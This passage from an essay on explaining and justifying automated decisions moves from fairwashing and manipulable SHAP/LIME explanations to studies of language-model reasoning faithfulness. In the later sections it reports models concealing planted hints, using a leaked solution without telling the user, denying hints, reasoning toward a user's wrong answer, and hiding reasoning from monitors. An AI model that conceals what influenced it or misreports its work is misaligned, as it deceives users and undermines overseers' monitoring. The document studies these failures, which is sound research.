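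Courts do look into a judge's motives when someone shows that bias or a bribe may have influenced an opinion. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that a bribe would be relevant, but call such cases extreme exceptions. Yet a bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so if good reasons were enough to justify a decision, the bribe wouldn't matter. Courts can ignore motives in ordinary cases partly because they assume that most judges are honest. There is much less reason to assume that a model trained on past decisions ignores race, and Tom can't produce evidence of bias in a model that nobody has examined.

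As Babic and colleagues also acknowledge, an appeal reviews a justification that already exists. In Tom's case the model has produced only a ranking, so the hospital has to write the first justification itself, for a decision it may not understand.

### A justification for either outcome

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how easily an organisation could defend decisions it had made for bad reasons. They used the records of 6,172 people whom a Florida county had assessed with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. To defend a "high risk" label, their program looked for one or two facts about the person, such as the type of charge and the number of earlier convictions. Among 4,937 past cases, people who shared those facts had to have reoffended significantly more often than the group as a whole. For a "low risk" label, they had to have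 reoffended significantly less often. The program could not cite race, age or sex, and anyone could check its claims against public records. But it could try every combination of facts and keep whichever one suited the decision.

Zhou and Joachims then had the program defend four sets of decisions about the remaining 1,235 people.

| How the system chose its labels | Decisions the program could defend |
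|---|---|
| COMPAS's own predictions | 91% |
| Perfect knowledge of who reoffended | 92% |
| Ranking people by race | 88% |
| At random | 83% |

The program could have justified either label for 68 per cent of the people. It justified the racist system's decisions almost as often as those of the system that never made a mistake, so a person who received a sound-looking justification would have learned hardly anything about the system that made the decision.

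Babic and colleagues could fairly reply that a correlation is not a moral justification, because justifying a system morally requires weighing the reasons on both sides and considering how it treats everyone. Comparing the labels by race would have exposed the racist system. They admit that people can generate false justifications, but think the duty to justify still restrains power because it forces decision-makers to give reasons that others can challenge.

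This restraint is weak if the decision-maker may choose its principle after seeing the result. A hospital can cite urgency if its model favours older, sicker patients, or years of life gained if it favours younger ones. Both principles are respectable, but neither affected anyone's place in the queue. If the hospital presents the principle as the basis of the queue, it is rationalising. If it says only that the queue fits the principle, that may be true, but the principle still has not constrained the hospital's decisions.

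Babic and colleagues partly guard against this, since they would object to a hospital that switched from treating the sickest to treating the poorest without announcing and justifying the change. Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would be a stronger safeguard, because a company would have to justify its system before using it on anyone. Even then, someone would have to check that the system followed the principle. Zhou and Joachims found that justifications often contradicted each other across cases, but that no obvious threshold separated dishonest ones from honest simplifications. They would prefer auditors to form their own hypotheses about the system and test them on its decisions.

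### Hildebrandt's stricter demands

Hildebrandt would rule out some of these justifications. She accepts only reasons that valid legal norms supply, while Babic and colleagues accept any "sufficiently acceptable ethical justification" and do not settle what makes one sufficient. Years of good-quality life may be an excellent moral reason for ranking kidney patients, but on Hildebrandt's view the hospital could rank them that way only if the law allowed it.

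Hildebrandt also wants Tom to be able to challenge his place in the queue before someone with the power to change it. Babic and colleagues would let him request a justification and criticise it, but they do not describe a body that could move him up. Malgieri is closer to Hildebrandt. He and Pasquale cite her textbook on legal justification and want companies to publish their justifications so that people can use them to contest decisions.

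Legal norms limit the reasons a hospital can choose from, and a challenge forces it to defend the one it chose. But neither would have protected most people from the racist system in Zhou and Joachims' experiment. Its defences cited no forbidden trait, and public records supported them. A defendant who challenged his label would usually have received a true statement about people with a record like his. To show what was wrong, he would have needed to know how the system labelled other people, or what in his own file had affected his label.

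## Tests of explanation methods for scoring and classification models

If Ana challenges the bank's refusal, it may send her a list of features and the points each one added to her score. This list can be flawed in three ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates how the model reached the score. The bank may have manipulated it by setting up the model or the explanation software so that the list hides something. Or it may be correct but not unique, because another method would produce an equally correct list with different features at the top. Writers on explainable AI often treat these faults as one, but fixing one may not fix the others.

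### Fair-looking rules for unfair models

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) how a company could explain an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. They trained one model to predict from American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another to predict reoffending in Florida. The rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women in the first model, and by 17 points between racial groups in the second.

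A search program then looked for short lists of if-then rules that imitated each model, penalising imitation errors, unfairness and length. Aïvodji and colleagues chose the best imitation among the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model. For the census model, the chosen list gave the same result as the model for 91 per cent of people but had a gap of only 6 points. A company could truthfully tell an auditor that these rules matched its model nine times out of ten. The mismatches would still matter, because they must fall disproportionately where the model treated men and women differently. The list for the reoffending model is less convincing because, although it reduced the gap to 8 points, it gave a different result from the model for one person in four.

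They also produced separate explanations for 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income group. With the heaviest penalty on unfairness, the program found rules for every one of them that gave the same result as the model and treated the men and women most similar to her equally. The rules only had to agree with the model about the woman herself, so a rule that put everybody in the lower income group would have passed.

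The rules for whole groups were slightly less accurate on new people, which suggested that an auditor might detect them by this drop in accuracy. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that such rules can also rationalise decisions about people outside the original group, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built deliberately biased models for which LIME and SHAP, the standard explanation software, usually gave harmless-looking explanations. One of these models judged German credit applicants by gender. Both teams showed what a dishonest company could do, but their results are not evidence that any bank has done it.

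### Methods that contradict each other

Explanations can also conflict even when nobody is trying to deceive. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods, which measure how quickly the output changes as each feature changes, to the same models. On a neural network trained on seven features of each defendant in the COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings of the features, so that those high on one list tended to be low on the other. The conflicts were worse on German credit records, which have twenty features. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

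Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations at work. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it. Krishna and colleagues also asked a group of researchers and engineers to choose between conflicting explanations. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because it could lead someone to discard an explanation that reveals a fault, such as a hospital model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk.

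The study's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners (12 of 14) either resolve conflicts by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them.

Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is unfaithful. In the formula that refused Ana, debt had a local weight of −2.4 and a SHAP contribution of −7, and both figures were right because they measured different things. Researchers cannot simply measure which explanation is more faithful, because the measures conflict too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that published measures rank the same pair of explanations differently. For example, one measure tests how well an explanation's weights predict changes in the output, while others depend only on which features the explanation singles out.

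*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That might make a model easier to describe, but the methods could also agree on a mistake, and the bank's staff would no longer have disagreement as a useful warning.

Some conflicts come from the data. Suppose income and job status are so closely correlated that a bank could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other on job status. A ranking that stays the same when the bank swaps one model for the other must be unfaithful to one of them, unless it declares a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Ana does not need a stable ranking, however, only an account that is faithful to the model that refused her.

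### What a feature's contribution leaves open

Suppose everyone agreed to use SHAP. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that its figures may still say nothing about what would happen if a feature changed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a comparison group.
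- If the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if it were considered alone.

SHAP and another method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could behave in almost any way away from the person's file, as neural networks of reasonable size can, and that some of the comparison group lies outside the range of changes in question. Under these conditions, someone who sees only the contributions cannot be sure of predicting how the model behaves near the file any better than by random guessing.

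More exactly, a test based on the contributions might be used to tell apart two behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. For any such test and any two behaviours, the worst-case chance of recognising the first and the worst-case chance of recognising the second add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

Suppose, for example, that two models use only income, and both give Ana 25 points and the comparison group an average of 20. SHAP must assign her income a contribution of 5 points in both models, because contributions have to add up to the difference between her score and the average. Yet a slightly higher income might raise her score in one model and lower it in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct such pairs for any feature and any contribution. So one cannot infer from a positive contribution that increasing the feature would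 raise the score, or from a zero contribution for postcode that the model ignores postcodes.

The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a bank might have. It does not apply if the bank is known to use a simple weighted sum, and does not cover LIME or plain gradients. To test ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. They changed individual features and checked whether the explanations would have predicted the effect on the networks' outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

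People use SHAP to predict the effect of small changes, though one could object that it was never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which inferred from contributions near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. One could also object that the networks for the tables were small.

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still give an applicant nothing to act on. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested explanations of refusals by logistic regression on home-equity credit data. In these tests, 92.7 per cent of LIME explanations and 77.3 per cent of SHAP explanations named no feature that the applicant could change to get approval. The explanations may well have weighted the features correctly, since logistic regression is close to a weighted sum. But some features cannot be changed, and only 41 per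 cent of the refused applicants could have reversed the decision by changing a single one. The study's alternative method tests possible changes on the model and highlights only the features that can help.

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model. They calculate that, for a model whose output changes only gradually, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether ten features together have a noticeable effect. The test would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and give no false alarms. A bank could easily run this test for Ana, but she could not run it herself.

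Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the negative result to other methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat a random sample of other cases. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. All three become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. Ana does learn from a counterfactual how the model treats the one altered file it describes, and this may be all she wants.

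Their result also suggests sending a guarantee about the model along with the explanation as a remedy. The bank had told Ana that each thousand euros of debt lowered her score by 2.4 points, and its estimate of how much she should repay was too low. Suppose it had added that this figure changes by at most 0.2 for every thousand euros repaid. Repaying *d* thousand euros would then raise her score by at least 2.4*d* − 0.1*d*². She needed 4.4 points, so she could have worked out that repaying 2,000 euros would be enough.

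### When the explainer is an opponent

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ask who chooses the explanation. They call a context cooperative when everyone wants the most revealing explanation, as when engineers debug their own model. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial context, because the applicant may use its explanation to contest the decision. The bank therefore has a motive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, and Bordt and colleagues identify several ways it can do so without falsifying anything.

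The bank can choose the explanation method. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to a model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave a large role to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest role to capital gains. The bank can also choose among the results of a single method. Using German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

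It can also choose the model. Two models trained on the medical records of people with diabetes made the same prediction for 94 per cent of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. Researchers also trained one model to recognise breast cancer and another of the same kind on randomly assigned diagnoses. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

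Finally, the bank can choose the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues demonstrate this with invented data, and their result is easy to reproduce with the formula that scored Ana, income − debt²/10. Ana earns 40,000 euros and owes 12,000.

| Comparison group | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | +6 | −7 |
| Applicants who earn 40,000 and owe 2,000 | 0 | −14 |
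| Applicants who earn 60,000 and owe 12,000 | −20 | 0 |

Every row is correct. A bank that would rather discuss her income than its treatment of debt could use the last one.

Many of these results are charts of explanations for a few individuals in standard research datasets, so they show how much freedom a bank has but not how often banks exploit it. Bordt and colleagues are right that there is no single correct way to divide responsibility among features, but they go too far when they conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. There is still a definite answer to what score the model would give Ana's file with a different postcode.

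*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how a bank could avoid that question. The bank favours one demographic group and tells a refused applicant that she would have received the loan with twice her income. That explanation may be true even if belonging to the favoured group would also have got her the loan.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This advice suits a regulator, but applicants have only their letters. Applicants could pool these letters, perhaps through a consumer organisation, and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved that this can take an enormous number of letters. An explanation like LIME's describes the model only for people similar to the applicant, so testing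 it requires decisions about other people in the same small region. If one applicant in a million is that similar to Ana, the organisation would need about a million letters to expect one match. The proof does not cover SHAP, whose explanations do not correspond to a definite region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an effective auditor needs more access to the model.

### Checks and guarantees

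Some newer systems check an explanation before anyone reads it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reports tests in which language models explained the outputs of other models trained on tables. An ordinary language model scored 0.74 for faithfulness, where a random explanation would score 0.5. In a second test, the researchers removed the feature that would seem most important by common sense and retrained the models. The language model's faithfulness fell to 0.60, while its fluency stayed at 0.99, apparently because it had relied partly on which features usually matter. A system that checked each claim in its draft with separate tools scored 0.70 for faithfulness in the first test and 0.71 in the second.

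Cryptography can prevent a bank from refusing Ana with one model and running its explanation software on another. *ExpProof* (2025) lets a bank prove, without revealing its model, that it used the same model for every applicant and computed each explanation by a method fixed in advance. The proof would not help against a model built to mislead the explanation method, since the bank would have computed the misleading explanation correctly. Someone must also choose the explanation method.

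Formal explanations offer a stronger guarantee. The program looks for a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take within some range. Dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. Ben's income was so low that he would have been refused whatever he owed. A formal explanation would have shown this, whereas his linear explanation pointed to his debt. Ana's refusal depended on her income and debt together.

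*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) surveys programs that compute such explanations for neural networks and for models that combine many decision trees. Exact methods become impractical for large networks. *FAME* (2026) computes approximate explanations for a network that classifies small photographs and measures how far they could be from the exact ones.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) distinguishes guarantees about an explanation's content from guarantees that it will stay much the same if the input changes slightly. The second kind does not ensure that an explanation is true, since a false explanation can also be stable. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes conditions in which a model's predictions remain reliable but the explanations have failed, and remarks that certification of explanations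 "barely exists". It proposes certifying a minimum level of faithfulness and a maximum level of instability.

Even with a formal guarantee, the bank can choose which explanation to give. Suppose a model refuses everyone with two recent defaults and everyone from Ana's postcode. Ana has two recent defaults, so either her defaults or her postcode would be enough to guarantee the refusal. The bank could send her a valid proof based on her defaults and not mention her postcode.

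### Which fault matters when Ana challenges the bank

If Ana only wants to know how to get a loan next time, the main danger is an explanation that misstates how the model reached its decision, but the bank can easily guard against this by testing its advice on the model first.

If Ana suspects discrimination, non-uniqueness is probably a bigger problem than manipulation. Manipulation requires a dishonest bank, but even an honest one has to choose a method and a comparison group. An explanation that leaves out her postcode could pass an inspection of the software, a check by cryptographic proof and a test of its accuracy, so she would have no false statement to point to.

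She can remove much of the bank's freedom by choosing the question herself and asking what score the model would give her file with a different postcode and everything else unchanged. She should ask about the score as well as the decision. If her postcode added 0.05 to her risk score of 0.8, her score without it would be 0.75, still above the threshold of 0.7, and the bank could truthfully say that changing her postcode would not have changed the decision.

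Manipulation matters again here, because the answer is useless if the bank runs a different model or misreports the result. Ana would need a court, a regulator or a cryptographic proof to confirm that the answer came from the model that refused her. Even an answer of zero would not rule out an indirect effect, since other features can stand in for a postcode. To test for that, an examiner would have to compare the model's decisions across many applicants.

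## Tests of the reasons language models give for their answers

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its scoring model with a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Staff give it her file and her letter about the disputed phone bills, and it returns a refusal with a paragraph of reasons, so the bank no longer needs LIME or SHAP to produce an explanation. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. The order of the text is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its decision, even if the trace looks more like a record of that decision than a letter written a week later.

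Recent tests suggest that this is a current problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers changed something in the model's input, and a second model then read the reasoning trace and judged whether the change had affected the answer. In two sets of tests, one of them a set of health questions labelled "Patient Opinion", the change shifted Astra's answers while the trace contained an "independent-looking rationale". Longer traces did not solve the problem in either set. If the bank's model behaved in the same way, a branch manager's remark that Ana seemed unreliable could change the decision, and the trace would mention only her defaults.

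### Planting an influence

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts to suggest a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples whose correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the cue.

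Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version of the test, which works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had used the same six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. When further training led the models to use hints more often, they mentioned the hints in their traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

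Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, did better than older kinds of model at reporting what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training.

Young tested twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. On 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate, but the type of hint mattered a great deal.

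| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

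The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, changed too few answers to compare. The traces were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to mention social pressure. This is a problem for Ana, because the improper influences in a loan file are more likely to resemble the first two rows. An earlier refusal by the same bank is somewhat like an answer from an earlier conversation, and the branch manager's remark is somewhat like the professor's opinion.

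### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, updates to the model or a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The last of these can have a large effect. Young also judged the same 10,276 cases by a second method, which counted a trace as faithful if it contained certain phrases, such as "professor said", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of language models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The stricter method asked a language model whether the trace *depended* on the hint to reach its answer. A trace can mention the professor, work through the problem and then present the professor's answer as its own result. An official can likewise list the branch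 manager's remark among the papers she considered without writing that it decided the case.

Chance can also distort the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If an answer changes to the hinted option by chance, a trace that omits the hint is accurate, but the test counts it as unfaithful. Young ran each prompt once with the model's randomness set to zero, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. OpenAI filters its results to limit the effect of chance.

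A refused applicant would usually see only the final answer. Young searched the traces and final answers for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for download, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That goes beyond the evidence, since the prompt asked the model only to select one option, and a short answer may have had no room to mention the hint. OpenAI found a result in the opposite direction on the "Patient Opinion" questions, where Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often than its predecessor's had, although its traces were less revealing.

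Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of final messages on a more realistic task. The model had to fix software when the solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer copy of the same package. It used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. The sample was small, so the differences between this figure and those for several earlier Claude models could be due to chance.

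Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since every explanation leaves things out. But leaving out a hint is different from denying that there was one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model used a hint and falsely wrote "I don't see any hints in this question".

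But the omissions in these tests fail Cardiff University's standard, because they hide the best point of intervention. The planted-hint test keeps only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer, so, apart from chance changes, removing the hint would have produced a different result. A trace that omits the hint directs the reader to the wrong factor. If Ana learns about her defaults but not about the manager's remark, she will spend a year paying her bills on time and may get the same answer.

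### Rationalisation without planted hints

One could object that researchers rigged these prompts, and that a bank would not put a professor's opinion in Ana's file. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. Suppose the bank asks whether Ana is a greater risk than Ben, then asks in a new conversation whether Ben is a greater risk than Ana. A model that answers "yes" both times might stress Ana's debts in the first trace and Ben's low income in the second, and each trace would look reasonable alone. They found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

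*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a serious example of a misleading explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Many philosophers would defend the stated principle, but it cannot have settled both answers. As with Babic and Cohen's racist judge, the problem is visible only when more than one case is examined.

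Sometimes a single trace is enough to show that a model's answer did not come from its stated steps. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The trace correctly gives the product of 2 and 3 as 6, but gives their sum as 23, then concludes that the answer is yes because 6 is greater than 5. The conclusion is right, but it does not rely on the sum the trace had just stated. A careful reader can spot this inconsistency, whereas nothing in either answer about the car looks wrong.

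### When the model needs its reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. They cut each reasoning trace off after its first sentence, then after its second and so on, and made the model answer each time. If the answer after two sentences of a ten-sentence trace was the same as the answer after all ten, the last eight had probably not affected it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

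They also warn that reasoning produced after a conclusion is settled can still be faithful. A loan officer might see at once that Ana has two defaults, decide to refuse her and then write two paragraphs about the defaults. The paragraphs would come too late to affect the decision, but they would correctly state the reason for it.

Tests that plant hints detect different faults from tests that shorten reasoning traces. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish three faults and match each with a test.

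| What is wrong with the trace | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| It gives plausible reasons for an answer that was already settled | Plant an influence and check whether the trace mentions it |
| The model needs to write the text, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Reword the trace, keep its meaning and see whether performance falls |

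Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different measures, and that none of them reports results for a full set of such tests. Anthropic, for example, publishes a score for "unfaithful thinking", which it defines as behaviour in the trace that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's output to the user. If the same rationalisation appeared in both the trace and the final answer, it would not surprise that reader, so the model would score well.

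The best evidence for reasoning traces comes from tasks that a model cannot do without them. OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem while doing programming work. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, to solve each problem. It could do so, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary text. The company's monitors also generally did much better when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions and answers, and better still when the trace was long.

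Fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning in a trace. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems without letting it write any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra can also adjust its traces to follow instructions. OpenAI told models to follow rules such as writing only in lowercase. Among traces of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent and its predecessor in 16.1 per cent. In one case, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a history question. Astra filled the trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered the question correctly.

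A loan application is probably closer to the history question than to the mathematics. The file is short, the answer is yes or no, and a strong model can very likely produce one without writing anything first. Its trace may still be accurate, but the bank cannot argue that the model must have used the reasoning because it needed it to decide. That argument would be stronger for Parent A's claim if the municipality's model had to compare hundreds of pages of medical records with the statute.

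### Reasons that help people predict

Mayne and colleagues object that planted-hint tests will stop working as models improve, because stronger models will no longer follow the hints. They propose to measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other decisions. If the bank's model gives Ana's defaults as its reason for refusing her, a reader should be better able to predict how it will treat a similar applicant who has none.

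They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether each person had heart disease, would leave their job or earned more than $50,000. The models answered and explained their answers. Other language models, acting as predictors, then guessed how the first model would answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score compares their accuracy in the two conditions:

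(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made predictions less accurate. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model had a positive score, from 0.11 to about 0.37.

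The explanations also helped more than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. If a model only composed plausible reasons for its answer, its explanations should help no more than another model's, so Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

Zerilli proposed comparing people's reasons with explanations of models. Mayne and colleagues have measured only the model side of that comparison, so their results don't show whether a loan officer's reasons would score above or below 0.37.

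As with Rudin's surrogates, though, useful predictions do not prove that an explanation gives the right cause. Mayne and colleagues took their similar cases from real records, which makes the cases realistic but preserves some of the correlations that can make a wrong cause predict well. For 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, all the predictors guessed wrongly after reading them. In the income task, changes in education and occupation made such failures more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not, so the models did not seem to be hiding social bias there. The dilemma about the four men and four women suggests that this finding may not hold for every task.

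### Tracing the computation

A more direct approach is to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model, produced particular answers. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and examined how they affected each other and the output.

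One of the questions was 36 + 59. The tracing showed two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got there, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This was a false account of how it had reached the correct answer. The model had learned that description from people's explanations of addition, but had learned to add in some other way.

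The researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with the computation behind it. The two matched on an easy problem. On a harder one, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by five and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the answer should have been 3. Tracing the computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. Without the user's suggestion, the model described using a calculator, but *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that tracing showed only a guess.

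*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post hoc reasoning as steps constructed to "rationalize a predetermined answer". The cosine example fits this definition, even though every written step came before the answer. A planted-hint test could have shown that the user's 4 affected the result. Tracing also showed how, by revealing which number in the written steps had been chosen to fit the 4.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, reports that its method for tracing a model's computation captures only a fraction of it, even on short prompts, and that a person needs hours to interpret the result. By 2026, Anthropic was using a quicker method on Claude Mythos 5.1. It trained a program to translate the network's internal activity at a given point into a sentence, and a second model compared these sentences with what Mythos had written. In some transcripts,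 Mythos reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the translation suggested that it had made the choice before it started reasoning. In others, Mythos left out a caveat that the translation showed as important.

These examples came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. The translations are also post hoc explanations. A separate program writes them in fluent English, and they could be wrong in the same ways as the text they are meant to check.

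### Would a traced cause be a motivating reason?

Critics of explainable AI say that machines have no motivating reasons to report. Tracing weakens this objection but does not fully answer it. In the cosine example, the model's written reasoning presented a calculation as the basis of the answer, but the researchers could show that the answer came from the user's suggestion. Davidson's distinction requires this kind of causal evidence.

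On the stricter view, being moved by a consideration also requires seeing something in its favour, and a number passing through a network does not obviously do that. Some of Anthropic's findings come closer. In one group of transcripts, Mythos took an important step that the user had not requested, and the translation described the user as having approved it. Approval counts in favour of acting, and if removing that internal state stopped the action, the state would be playing much of the role that a mistaken belief plays for Othello. Someone who thinks that motives require consciousness, or a real concern for what is right, would still not accept the state as a motive. It would be enough for Ana, who wants to know what moved the decision and does not need to settle whether the bank's software has a mind.

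Hildebrandt's argument would still hold even if tracing proved that the model refused Ana because it found two unpaid bills and represented unpaid bills as a sign that a person will not repay. The bank would then know why its model refused her better than most people know their own motives. But, much like the judge who told the court about breakfast, it would have explained the decision without justifying it. The network's internals cannot settle whether her disputed bills count as defaults under her contract, or whether the law lets the bank refuse her because of them.

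## Experiments on whether judges' written reasons show what moved them

Defenders of automated decisions often say that human officials also decide first and find their reasons afterwards. Lawyers have said this about judges for about a century. Researchers have tested the claim by giving sitting judges a realistic case, changing a fact that should not affect the outcome, and comparing the judges' votes with the reasons they wrote.

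### The hunch and the opinion

In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, said that he decided difficult cases by studying the material, brooding over it and waiting for a "hunch" about which side should win. A year later the lawyer Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* that judges commonly start from the result they want and work backwards to the rules. Both were legal realists, who thought that personality, policy and a sense of fairness influence judges at least as much as legal rules do. Formalism is the opposite view, that judges decide by applying the rules.

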